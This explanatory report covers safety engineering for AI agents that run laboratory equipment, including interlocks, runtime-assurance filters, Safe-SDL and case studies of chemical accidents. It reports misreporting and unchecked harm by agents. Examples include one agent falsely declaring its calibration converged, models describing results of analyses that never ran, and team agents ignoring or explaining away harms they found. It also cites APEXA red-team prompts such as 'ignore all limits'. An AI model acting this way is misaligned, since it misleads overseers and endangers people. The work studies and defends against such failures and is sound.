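Wang and colleagues, who built the trapped-ion gate, compared what their agent did during a run with what the same model answered afterwards. The agent was trying to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply by sending an opposing waveform through a coil. It adjusted the waveform's overall strength and timing, which helped at first. Progress then stopped because the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency by a different amount, so no single timing adjustment corrects them all. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings and repeatedly declared that the result had converged, until the operator told it to change its approach.

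Later, the researchers asked the same model the questions behind the operator's advice, one at a time and without the history of the run. It answered correctly on how to correct each frequency separately, how to measure the coil's response, which curve described the signal's decay and how to recognise the best achievable result. The researchers suspect that the model had kept to its existing approach during the run because each round of tuning added more text about tuning to the record.

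This was only one campaign, and the agent made scientific mistakes, not safety mistakes. The isolated questions also helped the model somewhat, because asking which curve fits the data suggests that the current one may be wrong. No isolated question could test whether the model would notice unprompted that it needed a new approach. The comparison therefore can't show how often an agent would overlook a hazard, and training may have made models more alert to danger than to a stalled calibration. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a correct answer on a safety test as proof that the model will raise the same hazard during a run.

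Wang and colleagues suggest having software detect a poor fit and prompt the agent to criticize its approach, which the agent did reliably when prompted. They also suggest restarting the task at intervals with a fresh context. A laboratory could also ask the agent at fixed points what has changed since the plan was approved and what could go wrong next. A restart may not be enough if the agent then rereads its own conclusions. The trapped-ion agent worked in many sessions and carried notes between them, so a reviewing model should probably see the goal and the raw readings before the notes.

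### Facts that the agent read earlier

More direct evidence about safety comes from outside the laboratory. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks in which a fact on one screen made an action on a later screen harmful. When shown the same pages and asked about them, the models flagged most of the harms they went on to commit. They answered that the agent should stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when it was in an email several screens earlier.

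A laboratory agent could fail in the same way by reading at 9 a.m. that someone has swapped the solvent in position 4, then heating that position at 3 p.m. without accounting for the change. Putting the fact next to the command should help, since the rate of harmful actions in *SEAM* was 17 to 27 percentage points lower when the fact was on the current record. Software could show the agent a vessel's contents and any unresolved warnings whenever the agent proposes a command for that vessel.

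A model that recognises a hazard may not act on it. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), which uses simulated household tasks, models identified hazards well in still images but less well while planning. With a second model added as a safety judge, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 71.1% of appliance-misuse hazards, up from 0.7%. Yet in a test where the model correctly identified 57.2% of hazards, the combined system dealt with only 32.5%.

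Access to tools may itself change a model's behaviour. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which follow the rules in text-only tests can take high-risk actions once they have tools, and that an external guardrail can hide repeated attempts at such actions. A laboratory should therefore review the dangerous commands its gate blocks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes telling agents that they may quit when a situation is risky or ambiguous. On laboratory equipment, quitting would also have to trigger the safe state.

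### What self-checks catch

An agent can also review its own work before the robot starts. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, turns a description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (*AutoLabs*, 2026) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, with ten runs of each, and compared two kinds of self-check.

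Guided checks look for one known type of error at a time. An earlier version of the paper, *AutoLabs* (2025), lists seven guided checks, including ones for units, delays, solvents and transfers between plates. An unguided check gives a model the whole procedure and the conversation that led to it, and asks the model up to five times to find any mistakes.

Guided checks made the list of steps more accurate. Unguided checks were better at correcting chemical amounts, reducing the error by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others. But they made the steps somewhat less accurate, mainly by splitting one addition of water into several. The comparison is not quite fair, because the unguided checks always used a reasoning model, o3-mini, even when the rest of the system used the weaker GPT-4o. Some of their advantage probably came from better arithmetic.

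Stronger reasoning had the largest effect on chemical amounts. Using o3-mini throughout instead of GPT-4o cut the error by 75% in single-agent versions and by 83% in versions with several agents. One experiment called for a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, which the GPT-4o versions treated as pure. Such a mistake can make a dose, and any heat estimate based on it, wrong by a factor of 100. Both models are now old, and current ones would very likely make fewer such mistakes.

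Omissions depended heavily on what the user had written. The system left out the final step of cooling the plate to 25 °C about half the time when the description didn't mention it, but almost always included it otherwise. A model surely knows that a plate at 80 °C can burn somebody, but the system often didn't use that knowledge when writing the procedure. None of the seven guided checks covers whether a procedure is dangerous. A laboratory could add one that does, though Panapitiya and colleagues didn't test this.

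Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia (*Inside AutoLabs*, 2026) that the model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grows. So the developers divided the work among several agents, each of which starts every task from its own instructions.

### Why agents in teams check less

Dividing the work among agents can create a different problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program couldn't both catch 95% of cases and stay within the budget, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

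The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A laboratory therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on a different task.

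Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

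Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for its safety, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the sepsis score 32 points above the ordinary team's. The specification alone did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

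Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and not on laboratory tasks, but laboratory agents often divide work in a similar way. If one agent closes a vent and another sets the heater, both may miss the dangerous combination described earlier. A sensible precaution would be to make one agent responsible for checking the whole procedure and to let it change any part.

### Which hazards leave time to reason

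In simulated replays of the chromatography campaign by Liu and colleagues, the agent reasoned for 10 to 24 minutes per campaign of 8 to 24 injections, or roughly a minute per decision. This caused little delay because each injection took an assumed 15 minutes. A hardware trip can act within a fraction of a second once its sensor detects the problem, but a slow sensor can add many seconds, as in the heater example.

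The model also has to start reasoning in time. In the chromatography system, a background program activates the agent when a new result arrives. If a similar agent supervised the oil bath and a fault began just after a check, the agent might not respond for 16 minutes. At 6 °C per minute, the oil would warm by 96 °C in that time.

These hypothetical cases show how much the available time varies:

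| Situation | Time before harm | Could a model that needs a minute prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hand enters the path of a moving robot arm | Under a second | No |
| A flask heats itself at 60 °C per minute, 20 °C below its limit | 20 seconds | No |
| An oil bath warms at 6 °C per minute, 20 °C below its limit | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Only if an alarm wakes it promptly |
| A waste bottle with 500 mL of space gains 5 mL every 15 minutes | 25 hours | Yes |
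| A plan contains a dangerous mixture | No limit until the agent sends the command | Yes |

A runaway reaction can move from the slow cases to the fast ones. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10 °C. Suppose a flask that loses no heat starts warming itself at 1 °C per minute. If r is the current rate of warming in °C per minute, and the reagents don't run out, the time until the temperature rises without limit is:

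time left = 10 ÷ (r × ln 2)

At the start, this gives about 14 minutes. The first 20 °C of warming takes almost 11 of them, leaving less than 4 minutes, and the flask is then warming at 4 °C per minute. After 40 °C of warming, less than a minute remains. A model that notices the slow early rise could stop the dosing, but one that checks every 15 minutes could miss the whole event. The flask needs an automatic trip in either case.

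### Misleading text

Agents read a lot of text that people wrote for other purposes, including labels, error messages and old logs. Wang and colleagues name malformed text in logs and error messages as a possible cause of unsafe commands, which is one reason their gate doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Outdated text can also mislead an agent. Suppose a log entry from last month says to ignore a heater's temperature alarm because the sensor is faulty. If a technician has since replaced the sensor, an agent that reads the entry may dismiss a real alarm.

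AutoLabs measured the effect of giving its agent the procedures from three similar past experiments. One version improved and another got worse, perhaps because some of the retrieved text was irrelevant or conflicted with the task. In another experiment, the agent passed "ammonia" to a calculation tool instead of "28% ammonia", and the tool used the wrong concentration. Dates and equipment numbers on log entries would help an agent recognise old information. Software could also copy names and concentrations from the inventory so that the agent doesn't have to retype them.

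### Do people trust the model too much?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often laboratory staff accept wrong safety advice from a model. The closest evidence is a test in which one experienced engineer worked with AutoLabs and corrected its mistakes. The engineer improved most of the procedures but overlooked missing stirring commands in one experiment, stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates in another and a stirring rate of zero in a third. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. The engineer may have trusted the system too much, but might also have missed the same errors in a colleague's procedure.

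A warning from the model doesn't help if the user misses it. In one experiment reported in *AutoLabs*, the system left density out of its calculations and noted this in its output table. The engineer caught the note but thought a non-expert might miss it.

A direct test would give chemists procedures with known hazards, half of them accompanied by a model's statement that it found no hazards. The difference in missed hazards between the two halves would measure overtrust. Overtrust could greatly change Radpour's calculation, in which a person and a model together miss only 6% of hazards. If the model's reassurance lowered the person's detection rate from 80% to 60% for the hazards the model had missed, the pair would miss 12%.

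## Which failures does each safeguard catch?

When a person trusts a model too much, another safeguard has to catch the hazards they both miss, and whether it can depends on the type of failure. The table applies ten failures to the stirred flask described earlier, assuming that every safeguard works and that the trip (the safety instrumented system) has its own thermometer. The entries for hazard judgment are rough estimates because nobody seems to have measured how often models catch these failures.

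| Failure | Trip | Incompatibility checker | Permissive or gate | Hazard judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error (2 mL per second instead of per minute) | Only once the flask is hot | No | Yes, if the rate exceeds a limit | Often |
| Mislabelled bottle | Only if the mixture heats up | No | No | Rarely |
| Stuck sensor | Yes, unless it is the trip's own | No | Not if it reads the same sensor | Sometimes |
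| Crashed controller | Yes | No | Blocks new commands only | No |
| Residue in a waste line | Only with a sensor on the waste bottle | Yes, if the record lists the residue | Yes, if it requires a flush | Sometimes |
| Unknown product | Only if it heats up | No | Only by blocking everything unlisted | Sometimes |
| Solvent left out | Only once the flask is hot | No | Yes, if somebody wrote the rule | Often |
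| Hazard spread over several permitted steps | Sometimes, and late | Rarely | Only if a rule covers the combination | Sometimes |
| Misread goal | Only if it breaks a limit | No | Yes, if a person checks the plan | Rarely, by the model that misread it |
| Limit set wrongly by a person | No | No | No | Sometimes |

**Mislabelled bottles** get past the checker, the gate and usually the agent, because all three rely on the label. The trip will miss the error too if the wrong liquid gives off a toxic gas without warming the flask. A robot with a balance could detect some swaps by weighing a measured volume before using the liquid. For example, 10 mL of water weighs 10 g, while 10 mL of concentrated sulfuric acid weighs about 18 g.

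**A crashed controller** can leave a heater at the last power it received. The agent may notice that its commands have no effect, but it has no other way to control the heater. Hardware that is independent of the controller still works. Klais (1987) describes a hydrogenation in which a faulty control unit let the stirrer fail. The pressure rose from 100 to 190 bar within minutes, but a strong vessel and a relief valve prevented damage.

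**A stuck sensor** can keep a permissive satisfied indefinitely. If the thermometer sticks at 35 °C, a rule that requires at least 30 °C will allow dosing at any real temperature. A model might flag a reading that hasn't changed in an hour of heating, and so could a simple program. A working sensor that measures the wrong thing is harder to detect. *Control*, a chapter of the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply used for firefighting. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent.

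**A missing solvent** was the immediate cause of a fatal accident in Cork, Ireland, in 2008, according to *Runaway Chemical Reaction at Corden Pharmachem, Cork* by Gakhar, Rowe and colleagues. The reactor contained no acetone when the next reagent went in. A permissive could have blocked that addition until the reactor reached a certain weight. A model reviewing the written procedure would probably notice a missing solvent, though AutoLabs often left out a cooling step that the user hadn't mentioned.

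**Misread goals** can produce a dangerous experiment from permitted commands alone. To a chemist, "dry the ether" usually means removing traces of water, but an agent might evaporate the ether until nothing is left. Old ether can contain peroxides, which become explosive when concentrated. The temperature and pressure could stay within their limits throughout. The agent is unlikely to catch its own misreading, but a second model given the original request might.

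**Wrong limits** are the only failure in the table that all three fixed safeguards miss completely. If a model has information that a reagent decomposes at 150 °C, it could identify a cut-out set at 180 °C as a possible error. It should report the discrepancy to a person and not change the limit itself, for the reasons given earlier.

### A flask that is too cold

A hypothetical case shows how a cautious decision can create a hazard. An agent has to add a reagent to a stirred flask over one hour, using a procedure developed at 30 °C. The reaction gives off heat, so the agent cools the flask to 0 °C as a precaution. The reaction is so slow at that temperature that half the reagent is still unreacted when the hour ends. The agent sees that the yield is low and warms the flask to 40 °C to finish the reaction.

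By the temperature-rise formula given earlier, the full dose could heat the mixture by 200 K if no heat escaped. The highest temperature the mixture can reach is therefore:

highest temperature = current temperature + unreacted fraction × full rise

This gives 40 + 0.5 × 200, or 140 °C. If the mixture starts to decompose at 120 °C, releasing more heat and gas, the flask could burst. The 140 °C figure is a worst case, because with slow warming some of the reagent would react before the mixture reached 40 °C and some of the heat would escape.

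**The incompatibility checker** passes every step. It looks up the two substances once, and a chemist has already approved the reaction because it is the purpose of the experiment. The checker gives the same result at 0 °C and at 30 °C.

**The range limits** also pass every step. If the software accepts temperatures from −10 °C to 50 °C, both 0 °C and 40 °C are allowed, and the dose and pump rate are as planned. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, defines a safe region over many variables at once, including temperatures, pressures and inventories. That region would catch this hazard only if somebody included the amount of unreacted reagent, which a thermometer can't measure directly.

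**A trip at 60 °C** works as designed but acts too late. It can turn off the heater and the pump, but the reagent is already in the flask. In the worst case, the reaction has heated the mixture by only 20 K of a possible 100 K when it reaches 60 °C. If the reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C, it is 64 times as fast at 60 °C as at 0 °C, and the mixture goes from 60 °C to 120 °C in only about eight seconds. The sheathed sensor in the earlier heater example lagged by 30 seconds, so a trip that used it would probably not have acted before the mixture reached 120 °C.

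**A permissive** that requires at least 30 °C and a running stirrer prevents the build-up. It refuses the agent's first dosing command at 0 °C, when the flask contains none of the reagent. The value of this rule depends on how fast the reaction is at 30 °C. If the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted reagent, the fraction left at the end of dosing is:

unreacted fraction = (1 − e^(−kt)) ÷ kt

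Here k is the reaction's rate constant and t is the dosing time. If half the dose remains at 0 °C, kt is about 1.6. At 30 °C the reaction is eight times as fast, so kt is about 12.8 and 8% of the dose remains. If the cooling failed at that moment, the flask would warm by 16 K, to 46 °C.

The permissive has to apply throughout dosing, because the agent could start at 30 °C and then turn on the cooling. If each dosing command lasts at most six minutes, as suggested earlier, no more than a tenth of the dose could enter after the last successful check. That is enough to heat the flask by about 20 K.

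**A model** could detect that the reaction is releasing too little heat. Ten minutes into dosing at 30 °C, the flask should give off heat at about 88% of the rate it would if each drop reacted immediately. At 0 °C, the figure is about 23%. The cooling system therefore removes much less heat than expected, and an agent that compares the coolant and flask temperatures could infer that reagent is accumulating. But an agent that chose 0 °C to keep the reaction under control may take the low heat output as proof that its plan is working.

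The right response is to stop dosing, keep the flask cold and stirred, and wait. At 0 °C, the remaining reagent would halve about every 26 minutes. After 90 minutes, less than 5% of the original dose would be left. If the flask were then warmed to 40 °C, its temperature could rise to no more than about 50 °C.

### Two real accidents with missing heat

Chemical engineers have known about this hazard for decades. *Thermally Safe Operation of a Semibatch Reactor for Liquid-Liquid Reactions* (Steensma and Westerterp, 1991) analyses how a low starting temperature or too much cooling can let reagent accumulate and eventually cause a runaway. A similar build-up preceded the 1996 explosion of a 2,300-litre reactor at a British dye factory, though it was probably not the only cause.

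*Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (Partington and Waldram, 2001) describes an accident at a factory that had made the same product for several years, at more than 100 batches a year. One batch overheated to 50 °C, so the operators paused the feed and cooled the reactor. They cooled it too much and resumed the feed at 25 °C, below the permitted range of 30 °C to 40 °C. The temperature fell to 21 °C and then rose to 60 °C in about an hour. Soon afterwards the reactor burst and threw its lid about 150 metres, but nobody was hurt.

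Laboratory tests later found that, when the feed ended, about 17% of the reaction's heat was still to be released at 50 °C, 28% at 40 °C and 80% at 30 °C. Most of the heat was therefore still to come at 30 °C, the lowest temperature the factory's own instructions allowed. A permissive requiring 30 °C works well in the hypothetical flask but would have given little protection here, so choosing the limit requires measuring the reaction first.

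Partington and Waldram estimate that about 30% of the reagent added in the accident had accumulated unreacted. Their simulations reproduced the runaway only when they included about 34 kW of extra heat as well, which might have come from a leaking steam valve. When the company rebuilt the plant, it added hard-wired trips and a way to dump the reactor's contents quickly into a tank of quenching liquid. Unlike a trip that only stops the feed, dumping deals with reagent already in the reactor.

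The other accident, at a Hoechst plant in Griesheim, Germany, in 1993, began when nobody restarted a stirrer after a check. Operators added a reagent to the unmixed liquid for five hours. Gustin (2001), in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents*, reports that the batch needed heating to stay at its usual temperature, although it normally needed cooling. This clearly indicated that the reagents weren't reacting, but the operators supplied the heat and carried on. The plant had an alarm for stirrer failure, but probably had none to warn operators that the stirrer hadn't been started.

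According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, a sample then looked wrong, and the foreman ordered more cooling. The technician who went to do this saw that the stirrer was off and promptly switched it on. The reagents mixed, the temperature rose from 95 °C to 155 °C, and the safety valves released about ten tonnes of chemicals over the plant and nearby suburbs.

An agent could easily make the technician's mistake. If a permissive reports "stirrer not running" after dosing has begun, the obvious fix is to start the stirrer, which could set off the runaway. A permissive for dosing therefore needs a second rule that blocks restarting the stirrer once unmixed reagent may be present. *What if Your Agitator Fails?* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises operators to get technical help before restarting, and to find out how long the stirrer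 was off and what was added to the vessel in that time.

### T2 Laboratories: a relief device with the wrong setting

In December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. The US Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the company had not recognised that its process could run away.

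The first step of the process reacted molten sodium with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. Operators started cooling the reactor at about 182 °C. Above about 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, which released much more energy. The company's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre flask without seeing this second reaction, and reported that the tests never went above 193 °C, about 6 °C below the temperature where it begins.

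On the day of the explosion, the cooling was insufficient, probably because part of the cooling system had failed. The system had no backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. All the ingredients for this step were already in the reactor, so a high-temperature trip would have had no feed to stop and could have helped only by starting a second cooling supply or opening a vent.

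The reactor had a fixed safeguard against pressure, a rupture disk that opened at 400 psi (about 28 bar). T2 had sized it for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. CSB's tests indicated that a disk set at 400 psi, whatever its size, was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A setting of 75 psi (about 5 bar) would probably have let the solvent boil off during the first reaction, carrying away heat before the second could start. The disk is therefore an example of a safeguard whose limit a person set wrongly.

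Good judgment in the years before the accident could have prevented it. Three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. It later made the batches a third larger. A design consultant had recommended a formal hazard study, but CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one. A current AI model shown the records of those early batches would very likely recommend stopping to investigate. But it would have to infer the danger, because CSB found no published information on the reactivity hazards of this process. The model also could not supply the correct setting for the disk without new measurements.

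Judgment could not have replaced the disk during the accident. The operator reported a cooling problem ten minutes before the explosion. One of the owners came to help and warned employees to get away because he expected a fire, then went back into the control room, where he died. In CSB's tests, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 37 bar per second, which is too fast for anyone to interpret a reading and open a valve in time.

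### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode did, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the beam. Without the filter in place, the strong beam could kill the patient.

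*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for many safety checks that earlier machines had performed with independent hardware. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. When this happened, the machine combined settings from both modes.

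The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had the same software error that killed patients on the later machine. At a teaching centre in Chicago, new students sometimes tripped the Therac-20's fuses and circuit breakers three times a week by editing the settings in unusual ways. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

The Therac-25 lacked an independent interlock, and judgment could not have replaced one. The machine took 0.3 seconds to shut off after detecting too much radiation, and in simulations of the first Tyler accident, the patient received about 100 times the intended dose in less than a second. Later changes included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse.

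Judgment might have prevented the repeated doses, but the machine's display was misleading, and an AI agent reading it would have had the same false information. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that the patient had received 6 units out of 202, probably because the strong beam had overloaded the radiation detectors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the display read "no dose" and the operator repeated the treatment four times.

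False alarms made this worse. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose faults on some days. The Tyler operator had learned to treat such messages as routine. An AI agent that reads a log full of harmless faults could also come to treat fault messages as routine.

After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to check the position of the turntable that carried the filter, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. The consultant and the regulator were right that the machine needed this interlock, but the manufacturer had not fitted it when the Tyler accidents happened the following spring, so their judgment protected nobody.

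A hardware backup can also lose its independence from software later. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Texas Tech: a limit that nobody enforced

In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a chemical detonated. The student belonged to a group that made and tested small amounts of explosive compounds. According to CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams but had told only some of the students about it. None of the students CSB interviewed knew of it as a strict limit.

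The injured student and a younger colleague needed enough of one compound for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they made a single batch of about 10 grams, 100 times the limit. They had found that small samples didn't explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed a larger amount wouldn't either. The student was stirring about half the batch in a mortar when it exploded.

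An authorization gate was the missing safeguard. On an automated system, the software that controls the weighing could block batches over 100 milligrams unless the professors approved them. It would also have to track the total, because an agent could otherwise make 100 permitted batches and combine them in one dish. Where people weigh chemicals by hand, software can't enforce the limit, so protection would depend on a written rule and someone to check that it's followed.

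The students used judgment. They had reasons for making a single batch and some evidence that wet material was safe, but it came from much smaller samples. A current AI model would probably know that a larger quantity of explosive is more dangerous and that a few successful tests don't prove it safe. But a model that had read weeks of notes about wet samples failing to explode might also accept the students' reasoning. A 100-milligram limit in the software would have applied no matter how convincing the argument for a larger batch seemed.

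### Unwritten rules and forgotten knowledge

Fixed safeguards tend to fail on hazards that nobody specified. The T2 disk wasn't chosen for a runaway reaction, and the alarm at Griesheim probably didn't cover a stirrer that never started. This fits HSE's finding that inadequate specification was the most common primary cause of control-system incidents. Leveson and Turner likewise write that most computer-related accidents have come from requirements errors, such as omissions, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors.

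Judgment can fail even on well-known hazards. Any chemist at Griesheim could have explained why a reactor needs stirring. Such failures are hard to predict because the same person or model may account for a hazard one day and overlook it the next.

Suppose an agent runs a dosing procedure 1,000 times, and the stirrer is off in 20 of those runs. A permissive that fails 1% of the time when needed would let through an average of 0.2 dangerous runs, while a model that misses the problem 5% of the time would let through an average of one. Suppose also that the flask is too cold in another 20 runs, and no rule covers low temperatures. The permissive would let all 20 through, while a model that detects the problem only half the time would stop about ten.

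The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. If a test shows that a permissive does not check for low temperatures, an engineer can add a rule and repeat the test to see whether it works. If a model overlooks the cold flask, a better prompt may help, but no single test can confirm the repair. When a model does notice missing heat, the laboratory can measure the reaction and use the results to write a permissive, so that preventing the next build-up no longer depends on a model noticing it.

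## How can fixed safeguards and model judgment be combined?

A laboratory that writes a permissive after a model notices missing heat has combined judgment with fixed engineering. There are three main ways to do this:

- With a fixed filter, the agent proposes each action, and fixed code decides whether it goes ahead.
- With a stop-only judge, a model reviews the actions that fixed code has passed. It can block them, but it can't release anything the fixed code has blocked.
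- With drafted rules, a model writes safety rules before the experiment, and fixed code enforces them during it.

A laboratory can use all three on the same equipment.

### A filter between the agent and the equipment

The trapped-ion gate, with its single-use tokens, is a fixed filter. An experiment at Argonne National Laboratory shows why such rules belong in code and not just in the model's instructions. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that analyses X-ray data and can also move motors. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the right response was to refuse, such as a request to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They tested four models on each scenario, using a simulated motor controller in place of the real one. With the safety rules only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, compared with none when five checks in the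 motor software enforced the rules.

The zero isn't surprising, since the checks block the same commands that the test counted as dangerous. The 15 failures are more informative, because those models had been given the rules. The test contained no harmless requests, so it can't show how often the checks would block useful moves.

Aircraft engineers have for years used the same idea, which is called runtime assurance. A simple, well-checked mechanism overrides a controller that nobody can fully check, whether that controller is a person, a neural network or another complicated program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected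 that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

One common design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. On the stirred flask, it would have four parts. The agent is the primary controller and pursues the goal of the experiment. A backup controller can only turn off the pump and heater while keeping the stirrer running and opening the cooling valve fully. A monitor watches the flask, and a switch gives control to the backup when necessary. Engineers verify the backup, monitor and switch, but don't have to verify the agent.

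The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The flask that the agent warmed to 40 °C with half its reagent unreacted was in a similar position, although its temperature was within the limits.

To avoid this, the monitor predicts the state each command would produce and simulates the backup taking over from there. If the simulated flask stays within its limits and ends in a known safe condition, the command passes. If not, the backup takes over immediately. It can still succeed because the monitor simulated this takeover before passing the previous command.

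This design suits laboratories that change models several times a year because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends limiting what a learned controller may do instead of trying to verify it completely. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and don't regard the filter as a substitute for that confidence.

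The disadvantage is that the agent can operate only in conditions where engineers have shown that the backup works. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes this as the main limit on Simplex designs. If engineers can prove that the backup works up to 60 °C, the agent has to stay below 60 °C, even if the backup would also work at 70 °C. The proof also needs a model of the process. Penkov and colleagues note that the safety layer on their thin-film machine has no model of how the films form. For a new reaction, researchers may not yet have measured the heat and reaction rate that the monitor needs for its simulation.

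### Safe-SDL: limits and transactions

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, adapts these ideas to self-driving laboratories. It combines operating limits, a check before each physical operation, and control barrier functions, which slow a process as it approaches a limit.

The operating limits define the safe region described earlier, which can also cover the positions of robot arms and the order of steps. *Safe-SDL* calls this region an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars.

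The check before each operation borrows from databases, where a transaction such as a bank transfer either completes fully or doesn't happen at all. Suppose an agent wants to add 50 mL of reagent:

1. The agent submits the request, and the software logs it.
2. The software reserves the equipment so that no other agent can change it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole addition, including the states between the start and the end.
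4. Fixed code compares the simulation with the operating limits.
5. If the simulation passes, the pump runs. The software aborts the addition if the sensor readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. The software confirms from the sensors that the result matches the request, and then releases the equipment.

Reserving the whole vessel would stop one agent from closing a vent while another turns on the heater. The final confirmation protects against commands that never arrive. At Argonne, the software connecting the agent to the models could drop a command without reporting it. Tripathi and colleagues found that models then described results from analyses that had never run. If the lost command were "open the cooling valve", the agent might report that cooling was on, but a flow sensor would show that it wasn't.

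*Safe-SDL* provides for "rollback" after a failure, but once an operation has begun, software cannot reverse it as it would a database change. For example, it cannot take a dissolved reagent back out of a flask. Each operation therefore needs its own safe state for the system to enter after a failure.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the method with an agent that planned to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command and suggested a slower addition. The agent's revised plan, to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, passed the check. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention, but it doesn't name the reagents or give the amounts, and it leaves deployment results to a later version. The paper therefore offers a detailed design but little evidence yet of how often it works.

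VERID, the Google system described earlier, draws on *Safe-SDL*. VERID's simulation failed to predict one error that could matter with reactive chemicals. Delley and colleagues report that after the robot mixed a trough of dye, a film of dye stayed inside the pipette tips and later washed into the wells. The film added 4.9 µL to an intended 12 µL, making the dose about 41% higher than planned. A filter that relied on the simulation, which didn't account for the film, would have underestimated the dose in any calculation of heat.

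### A barrier function for a hot flask

If the only safeguard is an 80 °C limit, a heater could run at full power until the flask reaches 79.9 °C, and the temperature could then overshoot. A control barrier function prevents this by reducing the allowed warming rate as the flask gets closer to the limit.

Let h be the distance to the limit, so h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. The rule is that h may shrink by no more than a set fraction of itself per minute. If the fraction is 0.1, then:

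fastest allowed warming = 0.1 per minute × (80 − T)

The rule lets the flask warm by up to 1 K per minute at 70 °C, 0.2 K per minute at 78 °C and not at all at 80 °C. A flask warming at this limit takes about 16 minutes to go from 70 °C to 78 °C, then approaches 80 °C without passing it.

The filter changes the agent's command as little as possible. At 70 °C, it passes a request for 0.6 K per minute unchanged but reduces a request for 3 K per minute to 1 K per minute. A larger fraction gives the agent more freedom but requires the equipment to respond faster near the limit.

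The calculation also has to run almost continuously. If the software worked out the allowed rate at 70 °C and held it for 15 minutes, the flask would reach 85 °C. The filter therefore belongs in the instrument's controller and not in the agent, which may take a minute to reason. Computing speed needn't be an obstacle, since a Simplex decision module that Jäger and colleagues built for a mobile robot ran in 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

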